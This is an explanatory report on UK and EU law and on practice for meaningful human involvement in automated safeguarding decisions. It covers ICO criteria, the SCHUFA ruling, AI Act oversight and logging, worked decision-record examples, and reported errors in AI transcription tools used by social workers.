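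Unlike an override, escalation also lets the department see the disputed cases together, so it can notice that the tool keeps misjudging the same illness and change the rule for everyone. Overrides could provide much of the same information if staff had to record their reasons, and the software already prompts them for one in the few cases where it permits an override.

The case for giving assessors the final say depends partly on their qualifications. Anderson found that the department had not checked whether all of them held the clinical qualifications the job requires. The department would need to check this before letting assessors overrule the algorithm, but it already has reason to check because it relies on the answers they enter.

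## When does the law treat human involvement as meaningful?

UK data protection law distinguishes decisions in which a person meaningfully took part from decisions that software effectively made alone, even if a member of staff signed them. When software decided alone, the organisation must give the person affected extra safeguards, and it often cannot lawfully decide that way if the software used health information. The Australian funding system would probably count as solely automated in the UK, because assessors supply the answers but neither they nor the delegates can change the result.

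One EU law restricts automated decisions more tightly, and another will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. None of these rules directly tests whether the human reviewer's decision is correct.

### The UK rules since 5 February 2026

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main British law on personal data, banned most significant automated decisions until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so a council defending a decision from January 2026 must still show that it complied with Article 22.

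Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging the human's involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The safeguards apply only to decisions that are both significant and solely automated.

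The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, interpreted these terms in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), refusing someone a public service or benefit has a legal effect. Cutting an older woman's home-care hours would presumably qualify. Effects on health, education or housing can be similarly significant, and a decision that hardly affects most people may greatly affect a child. Ranking a referral as low priority could also be significant if it makes someone in danger wait longer for help.

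The meaning of "decision" is less clear. The ICO says that software makes no decision when it only applies a rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But the ICO's *What is ADM?* explains that even simple systems can come under the rules. A council using a points table for home care could argue that its managers made the decision when they set the points. The person affected could reply that the table evaluates her health and circumstances, much like the benefit assessment the ICO gives as an example of an automated decision. Her argument seems stronger.

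Article 22C's safeguards require the organisation to tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it, have a human look at it again if they ask, and let them contest it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the explanation must concern the person's own case, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the request is complex, so someone who needs help to wash could wait three months.

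Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations that specify which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. Parliament has to approve the regulations but does not need to pass a new Act.

When police process data for law enforcement, they follow parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018, which cover only *adverse* effects. Police can also withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting other people's rights, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. They might need to do this to avoid warning a violent man that software had flagged him.

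If a British police force used a tool like VioGén, lawyers could disagree about whether a low rating had an adverse effect on the woman being assessed. She would keep any protection she already had, but would not get the extra protection that a higher rating would bring.

### Tighter limits on health data

Article 22B restricts the use of special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion, sex life and sexual orientation. A solely automated significant decision can use such data, even in part, only if one of two conditions is met:

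- the decision relies entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

Home-care assessments nearly always contain health data, and school alerts often do too. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) counts an inference as special category data if the organisation sets out to make it or treats someone differently because of it, however uncertain the inference is. Software that labels a pupil as possibly suicidal therefore creates health data about her, even if the label is wrong because she was writing an essay on *Hamlet*. Criminal records are not special category data, so a score that used only police call-outs might fall outside Article 22B.

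Consent will seldom work in safeguarding. People must give it freely and be able to withdraw it, but parents who fear losing a child may not feel free to refuse. Asking a woman for consent could also alert a husband she is afraid of.

Legal authority is a more promising route. The ICO accepts that a general legal power may be enough, even if the law doesn't mention automation, provided automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. The organisation should document why it is. Safeguarding children and people at risk is one of the substantial public interest conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018.

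A council could therefore argue that its duty to make enquiries authorises an automated decision, but it would still have to explain why a person could not look at the case first. Explaining this would be difficult for a team with 30 referrals a week, and easier for a service that must respond to a suicide threat at 3am.

Article 22B also bars organisations from relying on recognised legitimate interest for automated decisions. This legal basis lets them use personal data for certain approved purposes, including safeguarding vulnerable people, without weighing the purpose against the person's interests. Public authorities already cannot use it for their official tasks, so the restriction mainly affects charities, private care agencies and independent schools. They can still use it to share a concern, but not to let software alone make a significant decision about that concern.

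### The regulator's criteria

According to the ICO's draft, a person's involvement is meaningful if they:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- are able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

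The ICO says this list is not exhaustive, and that reviewers should apply it to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. People who only designed the system or entered the data do not count as human involvement in the decision.

Reviewers must also be able to use their authority to change a decision. In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The 2026 criteria do not mention penalties. But a British employer that disciplined staff for departing more than 1% from a prediction, as naviHealth reportedly did, would struggle to show that its staff had any real discretion.

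It is unclear how many of the criteria are compulsory. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. In the draft, human involvement "must" be active and come before the decision takes effect, but the five criteria are listed under "should". An organisation with an untrained reviewer could therefore argue that it had followed poor practice without breaking the law. A court might still decide that a reviewer who did not understand the score could not have been meaningfully involved in the decision.

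The ICO's draft does not say how long a review should take. In one example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although the example does not say that the manager spoke to the worker. A light review may be enough for a few late arrivals, but it would be much harder to defend when the cause of a bruise is disputed.

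Organisations may also misjudge whether their own staff pass the test. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and infers that people remain involved in many of these systems.

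The ICO's work on recruitment casts doubt on that inference. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their tools as decision support, but that the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The impact assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Because that figure is self-reported, it is little evidence of whether their checks would satisfy the ICO.

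### The final guidance has not appeared

The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May. In July, *Technology*, its list of guidance in development, gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still called the guidance forthcoming. There is therefore no final text yet, and the criteria could change.

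The regulator has since changed. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still uses the initials ICO, and its advertising report appears to keep the draft's general approach. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* summarises the report as saying that the rules can still apply to a decision with some human involvement, and that meaningful oversight requires more than reviewing results afterwards.

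The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, covering children's data. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, this duty began on 12 May 2026, and the code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

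### EU law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU GDPR still has the form of Article 22 that the UK abandoned, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use special category data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The preamble adds that solely automated decisions with these effects should not concern a child, but a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles.

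Breaking these rules can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to a fine of €825 million against Uber.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and said the lender had made the decision.

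The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have denied deciding anything and the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is in principle a ban that applies even if the person never objects.

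Like SCHUFA, a company that sells risk scores to a European council may be making the decisions itself if staff follow its scores almost automatically. It would then need an exception under Article 22. But the Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a high agreement rate alone would not prove that staff had done so. The case also concerned a private contract, so a supplier could argue that the ruling does not extend to public services.

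British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, but they can take account of them. The ICO's draft seems consistent with SCHUFA, because it defines a decision as a conclusion that may influence the actions people take. A British lawyer could therefore argue that a score was the real decision, and that the official who routinely confirmed it did so only after the decision had been made. The other side could reply that Parliament wrote its own test, which depends on the official's part in the final decision.

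### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not a person is involved in the decision. Its strictest duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk. The Act does not apply to a British council using an AI system in Britain, but it can apply to a British company that sells one in the EU.

Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. They must also be able to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

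The British test, as the ICO applies it, is whether somebody really reviewed each decision, while Article 14 is mainly about whether the system makes effective oversight possible. A tool could have a very good override button that nobody uses. Article 14's wording on automation bias is also modest, since staff who know about the bias may still have it. The article does not set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch.

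The Act's list of high-risk uses does not match safeguarding work neatly.

| Use | Is it on the high-risk list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets public home care, or how much | Yes | Covers eligibility for essential public services |
| Police rating of someone's risk of becoming a crime victim | Yes, if the software counts as AI | Named in the section on law enforcement |
| Prioritising emergency calls | Yes | Named in the section on essential services |
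| Choosing which reports of child abuse to investigate | Uncertain | An investigation is not obviously a public service for which a family is eligible |
| Alerts about pupils who may harm themselves | Probably not | The section on education covers admissions, assessment and cheating in tests |
| Drafting a social worker's notes | Usually not | Could change if the draft also assesses eligibility |

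Police in Spain could argue that the second row does not apply to VioGén, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. VioGén uses a fixed formula, but its designers fitted that formula to thousands of past cases, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is an AI system under the Act.

Suppliers can also argue that a tool on the list is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work, such as sorting files. They cannot use this exception if the tool profiles people, which most risk scores do.

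The AI Act's duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The GDPR already applies, and the AI Act will not replace it.

### A lead who investigates each alert

Suppose software at a school sends the designated safeguarding lead three alerts a day about what pupils have typed. The lead, who has been trained in the software, reads each message in context, checks the pupil's file and speaks to a teacher. Nothing happens to the pupil until the lead decides what to do.

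This probably meets all five of the ICO's criteria. If so, Articles 22B and 22C would not apply, but the school would still have to follow the rest of data protection law. Article 22 of the EU GDPR would probably not apply either, because the lead does not draw strongly on the alert. The lead uses it to see where to look, then decides what to do next based largely on the conversation with the teacher.

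The answer could change if the software also acted by itself. If it emailed a pupil's parents at midnight saying she might be suicidal, the lead's review the next morning would come too late to change that decision. The email could put her in danger if she had been writing about violence at home.

Lawyers could also disagree about the pupils who trigger no alert. A parent whose son's messages were not flagged might argue that the software had assessed him as safe with no human involved. The school could reply that the software makes no decision when it sends no alert, and that staff could still have acted on anything they noticed. If the parent were right, the school might have to explain thousands of decisions not to send an alert, and let pupils contest each one. A court would probably be reluctant to go that far, but the ICO's broad definition of a decision does not clearly rule out the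 parent's argument.

### A clerk who approves 200 scores an hour

Suppose a council's software reads care assessments and places each person in a funding band. A clerk sees the person's name and band and clicks "approve" or "change". The clerk makes 200 decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds.

The clerk can change the band, and does so before the council applies it. But the clerk cannot read an assessment in 18 seconds, and so cannot consider the facts behind the score. The decisions are probably solely automated. In 2019 the ICO warned that this could happen when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. European data protection authorities took a similar view in their guidelines on Article 22.

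The ICO considers each decision separately, so careful work on a few cases would not make human involvement in the others meaningful. Suppose the clerk spends five minutes on each of five difficult cases. That leaves 35 minutes for the other 195, or about 11 seconds each. Human involvement could then be meaningful in only the five difficult cases.

The council might answer that a nurse had already visited each person. If the nurse only filled in the form, the ICO would treat this as data entry. The council would have a much better case if the nurse recommended a band and had the authority to insist on it, and the software only checked the arithmetic. The nurse would then provide the human involvement, and the clerk's speed would matter less.

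If the council loses that argument, it has probably broken the law many times, because the clerk would approve 1,400 such decisions in a seven-hour day. The council believed that a human was deciding, so it may never have offered the four safeguards. It also used health data, so it needed to meet a condition in Article 22B.

### A manager who sees only appeals

Finally, suppose the council removes the clerk. The software sets the band and sends the letter, and a manager looks at a case only if the person appeals. The manager is well trained, reads the whole file and often changes the result.

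In this case, the decisions are solely automated because the manager becomes involved only after the council has applied them. The ICO gives a similar example of a bank whose system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, where staff review a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The council's decisions would still be solely automated even if the manager corrected every mistake that reached the appeal stage.

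The manager's review can still provide one of the four safeguards in Article 22C, the right to human intervention. The council would also have to explain each decision, invite people to respond and tell them how to contest it. Since care assessments contain health data, the council would need either explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. Any dispute would probably be about whether automation was the most reasonable and proportionate way to set the bands. Evidence that the manager often changed the result would help the person challenging the council.

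The UK and EU rules would differ most for a similar system that used no special category data. A British council could run it with the four safeguards if it had a valid legal basis for using the data. A council in the EU would first have to show that a law authorised the automated decision or that one of the other exceptions applied. Otherwise, the decisions would be unlawful even if every person had a prompt and careful appeal.

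## What should a decision record contain?

A decision record should contain what information the system had, what it showed, what else staff knew, who decided, why, and what happened next. When a council raises an older woman's priority, the staff involved know why, but two years later her daughter, a judge or a new social worker may have only the file. A council that claims meaningful human involvement in its decisions will need the same information to prove it.

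*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) considers what records an organisation should keep so that others can review an automated system, from the decision to buy it through to later audits. For staff use of the system, the paper lists the inputs and outputs, how the system presented results, its version and the time. The organisation also needs to record what staff actually did, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. The paper leaves the format of these records to later work.

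*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a format for recording a single decision. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes tested the format mainly on invented records about matters such as image licences, so the proposal is an argument about what readers need, and no evidence yet shows that such records protect anyone.

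### From questions to fields

The record should contain a dated and timed snapshot of the inputs the system used. A link to the woman's file is not enough, because staff keep adding to it and it will soon contain facts the system never had. The snapshot should include blank fields, since some tools treat a blank as "no". The record should also list the software version and the cut-offs in force, because the same answers can produce a different ranking after an update, or after managers change a cut-off to shorten the queue.

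The record should reproduce exactly what the system showed staff, which can differ from what it calculated. Staff may see a colour, a label or a place in a queue and never look at the calculated score. Researchers could study the scoring fault in Allegheny County only because the county had kept the scores that staff saw.

One of the two fields on what the human knew records the reviewer's own view before seeing the output, which gives some indication of whether the output changed their mind. Reviewers can't always form a view first. In a queue sorted by score, the reviewer sees the ranking before opening the case, so the accurate entry is "saw the ranking first".

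The other field holds evidence from outside the system, with its source and time, and anything the lead tried to find out but could not. Staff should separate what a neighbour saw from what they themselves infer from it. *Friend not Foe* (Case Recording Steering Group, 2022), which covers social care in Wales, includes separating fact from opinion in its description of good recording.

The record should give the name and role of the person who decided, and the time of the decision. If someone else had to approve the decision, the record should name them too, and if no one else had to, it should say so. In its *Keep accurate records guidance*, Oranga Tamariki, New Zealand's child protection agency, asks staff to document approval for key decisions that need it.

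The record should state the decision and, briefly, its limits. Brandes warns that later readers stretch the meaning of status words, taking "accepted" to mean "true". In safeguarding, a colleague could read "low priority" as "safe", or "enquiry opened" as proof of abuse. The reasons should include the facts that decided the matter and any option the lead rejected.

The rest of the record covers what followed:

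- the action, with a named person and a deadline
- what staff told the person and how she can challenge the decision, or why they have not told her
- the outcome
- corrections, which staff date and add next to the original wording, not over it.

### A completed record

In an invented case, a pharmacist tells a council on Monday 2 March that a 79-year-old woman has failed to collect two repeat prescriptions. The council's tool, a fixed points table that scores the referral form out of 100, ranks her as low priority. On Tuesday a neighbour rings to report bruising. The safeguarding lead, J. Harris, raises her priority.

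| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Referral form at 16.10 on 2 March. Aged 75 or over: yes (10 points). Missed medicines: yes (12). Injury seen: no (0). Earlier referrals: none (0). Who lives with her: blank (0). |
| Version and cut-offs | Points table 3.2. Low below 40, medium 40 to 69, urgent from 70. |
| Output as displayed | "22 LOW. Contact within 28 days." Green label, 61st of 74 in the queue. J. Harris opened it at 09.31 on 3 March. |
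| Lead's view beforehand | Urgent. J. Harris entered this at 09.25, after reading the referral and the note of the neighbour's call. |
| Other evidence | Neighbour, 09.05: on Sunday saw dark bruises on both upper arms. The woman said she was clumsy. Her nephew moved in in January, and on Monday he told the neighbour that she was asleep. GP surgery, 09.40: no record of a fall, and no medicine that makes bruising likely. Not known: her own account with nobody else present. |
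| Decision | J. Harris, safeguarding lead, raised the priority from low to urgent at 09.50 and opened a section 42 enquiry. This does not establish that anyone hurt her. |
| Reasons | The form had "injury: no" because the pharmacist had not seen her arms. Bruises on both upper arms can come from gripping, and nobody has recorded a fall. She stopped collecting her medicines after the nephew moved in. I considered phoning her first but rejected this because he might answer. |
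| Approval | The lead can raise a priority alone. |
| Action and deadline | Social worker P. Lowe to visit by 15.00 today and speak to her alone. If nobody answers, P. Lowe rings J. Harris, who decides whether to call the police. |
| Notice to the person | P. Lowe to explain the concern, the enquiry and how to object, in person. No letter or call, because the nephew may intercept it. P. Lowe did this at 14.35. |
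| Outcome | 4 March: she told P. Lowe that her nephew gripped her arms during a row about money. Enquiry continues. Next review 10 March. |
| Corrections | 5 March, J. Harris: the neighbour now says she saw the bruises on Saturday. Original entry kept above. |

Anyone can add 10 and 12 to get 22 and confirm that the tool applied its rule correctly. They can also see how much of the override came from the missing fact. If "injury seen" is worth 30 points, a corrected form would have scored 52, which is only medium. The rest of the override came from the lead's judgement that medium was too low for a woman whose nephew was answering her door. If many overrides look like this one, the council may need to change the points as well as the form.

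The record would be just as good if the woman had in fact fallen against a wardrobe. Brandes separates the quality of a record from the merits of the decision, and invents an example of a truthful record that exposes a mistake. A rule applied only to changes made to a clinical trial after it began. The record listed a start date later than the change, yet the system had applied the rule anyway. A reader could find the error by working through the rule again, but checks that tested only whether the record was complete and consistent would miss it.

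### Removing one field at a time

Brandes justifies each part of the format by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record lacked it. The table applies the same test to the woman's record.

| Missing field | What a later reader could not tell |
|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Whether the tool had the bruising when it ranked her as low. Her file now mentions it, so the ranking would look absurd. |
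| Version and cut-offs | Whether 22 counted as low under the rules in force that day. |
| Output as displayed | Whether the lead overrode the tool or agreed with it. |
| Lead's view beforehand | Whether the lead had reached a view before seeing the score. |
| Other evidence | Who reported the bruises, and whether the lead looked for an innocent explanation. |
| Decision | Whether P. Lowe's visit was part of a formal enquiry or a courtesy call, and who sent P. Lowe. |
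| Reasons | Why the lead chose urgent over medium, and a visit over a phone call. |
| Approval | Whether the lead had the authority to act alone. |
| Action and deadline | Whether the visit was on time, and whose job it was. |
| Notice to the person | Whether she knew about the enquiry, and whether the lack of a letter was a precaution or an oversight. |
| Outcome | Whether the override found someone in danger or led to a needless enquiry. |
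| Corrections | Whether the neighbour changed her account or a clerk typed the wrong day. |

If the technical log survives, the council may be able to recover the inputs, the version and the score. But the lead's view before seeing the score and the reasons for the decision exist only in the lead's memory until someone writes them down.

A record can have a complete set of fields and still be useless. Brandes emptied every part of a test record that the format's basic check allowed to be empty, including all 19 fields that carried the real answers, and the record still passed. Stricter checks caught the blanks, but a field can also be filled with uninformative text. In the format's own example records, five quite different kinds of decision had the same template text about how to challenge them.

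Real records have the same weakness. When online platforms remove or restrict content in the EU, they must submit a statement of reasons to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms. The database has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements had no free text explaining this. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Content moderation is also very different from safeguarding, but "raised on professional judgement" in the reasons field of the woman's record would likewise fail to explain the decision.

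### Agreeing with the system, or taking no action

A decision record should give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding one, though many organisations would think of using it only for overrides. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 recommendations in a year, accept 950 and write reasons only for the 50 they reject. The council then has good evidence about the 50, but for the other 950 it cannot distinguish a manager who rang the family and agreed from one who clicked "accept" without checking.

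Suppose no neighbour had rung and J. Harris had accepted the low ranking. A useful reason would be "rang her at 10.15, she was alone, she now collects her tablets from the chemist near her sister", because someone could check it and it would matter if a second referral arrived in April. "Agree with score" would not help the reader.

A decision record should include the reason for dismissing an alert, because the next alert may concern the same person. In October, a school's designated safeguarding lead may rightly dismiss an alert about a pupil's self-harm search because the search was for homework. If another alert arrives in November, a deputy needs to know whether anyone spoke to the pupil or just assumed it was homework. The software may also use the earlier dismissal, as the ranking tool did for the woman whose two closed referrals helped keep her priority low.

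Professional rules already set out what people should record about their decisions. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to record the decisions made, the actions agreed and who is responsible for them. Its *Recording decisions* explains that this includes decisions to take no action. Procedures Online's *Record Keeping*, which covers adult safeguarding on the Isle of Man, asks for clear reasons for acting or not acting. It adds that good records also protect workers by showing what they knew at the time.

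Nobody can write a reason for every pupil who triggers no alert. Brandes's test is whether anything was unsettled. If nothing was, as on a day with no alerts or concerns, an ordinary log of events is enough. An alert needs a decision record because somebody has to judge it. If a teaching assistant raises a concern about a pupil the software has never flagged, the DSL also has a decision to make and should record it, with "no alerts" in the output field.

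### Explanations written afterwards

Some systems give reasons with their results. A risk tool may list the three facts that raised a score, and a chatbot may write a paragraph about why it put a referral at the bottom of the queue. The record should contain this text exactly as staff saw it, in the output field with the score, because it may have influenced them.

How much an explanation reveals about the calculation depends on the system. Anyone can check an explanation from a points table by adding up the points. With a complex learned model, the list of facts usually comes from a separate calculation that approximates what the model did. A language model's explanation is also generated text. It may be accurate, but a clear and plausible paragraph doesn't show how the system reached its result. If the chatbot writes that a woman has "no recent injuries", the lead should check this against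 the input snapshot, like any other claim.

Even an accurate explanation would leave a lot out. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the cause of a bad decision often lies outside the model, in the purpose managers bought it for or the assumptions they made about it. In the woman's case, the model worked correctly, and the problem was that the pharmacist had never seen her arms.

Brandes's format treats a model's output as evidence and requires a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. For the same reason, a lead should not paste the system's explanation into the reasons field. The record would then look well reasoned but contain none of the lead's own reasons. If software drafts the reasons for the lead to edit, the council should keep both the draft and the final version.

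The reasons people give also become less reliable with time. Brandes cites a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling that a government agency could later elaborate on the reasons it gave when it acted, but could not supply new ones. The ruling is American law about agencies in court, but the worry behind it applies to any file that staff complete after a death or a complaint. Brandes's format therefore stores the time of the decision and the time of the record separately, and one of its checks flags a gap of more than 24 hours. In an emergency the lead should act first and write the record afterwards, and the two times will show that order.

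### What the law and professional guidance require

Cobbe and colleagues note that English public law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them for a serious decision can sometimes be unlawful. A UK provision on *Reviews of children’s cases* requires the responsible authority to write down the information it obtained, what happened at its meetings and what it decided, but the list does not include reasons.

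Northern Ireland's rules on council *Meetings and Access to Information* require more, though in a different setting. An officer who makes an executive decision must produce a written statement as soon as reasonably practicable, giving the date, the reasons and any alternatives the officer considered and rejected. A safeguarding team could adopt the same list.

Local procedures give more practical detail. Wakefield Council's *Recording and keeping records* tells adult social care staff to record, where relevant, the time and type of each contact, who made it, who was present, what they discussed, and who decided what. A worker could follow all of these instructions and have a good note of the neighbour's call, but still leave out the score, the cut-off and the version of the tool.

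Schools have a duty more directly related to the software, but it concerns whether the software works. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), the consultation on the current edition, proposed that schools check filtering on all internet-connected devices and record the checks. Such a record could show that filtering had failed on the library computers, but not why a safeguarding lead dismissed an alert.

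The closest match is *Human review*, part of the audit framework of the UK data protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override AI decisions, and to log human review decisions in general, including what the reviewers considered. On a natural reading, this covers agreement as well as override. Organisations should also be able to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if one reviewer has made serious mistakes, which is hardly possible without a record of the earlier reasons.

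These are the regulator's expectations, and an organisation can try to meet its legal duties in another way. The page also does not list what a log entry should contain, so an organisation could record "overridden, family circumstances" 50 times and claim to have met these expectations. The page still describes the legal risk partly in terms of the old Article 22.

### What automatic logs will cover

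The EU AI Act concentrates on the technical log. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. They need not record why a verifier accepted the match.

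Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months would be short for safeguarding, where a complaint or an inquiry can come years later. Organisations must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which is one reason to include a notice field. Article 26 does not require reviewers to write down their reasons. These duties, like the Act's oversight duties, do not start until December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list.

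Two technical standards will fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, describes the drafts. Routine operation, automatic monitoring and human interventions would trigger log entries. The entries would include error codes, failed operations, recovery attempts, times, components and, where privacy permits, the user's identity.

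An override would therefore probably be recorded. It is less clear whether an accepted recommendation would be, because the draft refers to interventions. The international draft does not require a fixed format, but an annex offers a sample structure that organisations can adapt. Nothing VDE describes would record the neighbour's phone call.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. Neither was final, so both may have changed since. A supplier that promises to comply with them is promising a good technical log, but the council will still have to design its own decision record.

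### The time it takes, and a short form

A form as detailed as the woman's would be excessive for most school alerts. In the earlier example of a school with 1,000 pupils, the software raised 114 flags a year, 16 of them correct, and the designated safeguarding lead spent 38 hours checking them. If each full record took 15 minutes, writing them would add 28.5 hours, a 75% increase. In its audit framework, the regulator expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and that has to include the time spent writing records.

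Writing full records for the 16 correct flags and two-minute records for the other 98 would reduce the total to about 7 hours. The two minutes and the 15 minutes for a full record are invented, so a school should time its own staff before relying on these figures.

Long records have drawbacks besides the time they take. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can hide what matters, because reviewers have too much to sift through, and that detailed records about marginalised or vulnerable people can harm those people if the records leak. Longer forms can also encourage bad entries. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

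The easiest saving is to have the software fill in everything it already knows: the input snapshot, version, cut-offs, display, time and name of the user. The lead then has four things to write. For an alert about a pupil who typed "why did Eva Smith kill herself", the short form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checked | English teacher confirms that the class is writing about *An Inspector Calls*, in which Eva Smith dies. No earlier alerts. Form tutor saw her this morning and had no worries. |
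| Decision | No action. |
| Deciding fact | The phrase comes from the essay question. |
| Look again if | Another alert this term, or any concern from staff. |

The short form has no field for the lead's view before the alert, because the alert brought the pupil to the lead's attention. The last line serves the same purpose as the limits in the full record, reminding a deputy that the lead closed one alert and did not declare the pupil safe. A drop-down menu of reasons would be quicker still, but it would probably produce the kind of template text that Brandes found.

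A team needs a rule for when the short form is not enough. A sensible one would require the full record when:

- the decision raises or lowers someone's protection, care or priority
- the evidence conflicts, or staff disagree about it
- the person already has an open case, or this is a repeat alert
- the lead had to decide without a fact that they tried to get.

The woman's case would meet the first and last of these conditions. Accepting her low ranking after a reassuring phone call would meet none of them, so a four-line record would be enough.

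The rule will sometimes be wrong, and a case that looked routine in October will turn out to be important in March. If the software saved its inputs and what it displayed at the time, staff can still look them up. They can't look up what the lead knew unless the lead recorded it, so even the short form needs a specific fact, written by the lead on the day of the decision.

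## Can the record be trusted, and who may read it?

Many British social workers now record visits on a phone and use an AI tool to transcribe the recording and draft the case notes, which they then check. In 2025, 85 councils were using one such tool, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). A safeguarding lead can fill in every field of a decision record properly and still decide badly if the notes it is based on describe something that never happened.

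### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI and data affect society, published a study of note-taking tools in social work. The study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers and technical experts, among others. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on adult social care law, says the interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, so suppliers have probably updated the tools since. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, explained the findings in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

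The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. Some halved the time they spent on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Some could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

But one tool wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts. The client had "at no point" talked about suicide, according to the social worker, who is quoted by BASW, the professional association for British social workers. The worker deleted the sentence before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or described the weather when the important point was a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific".

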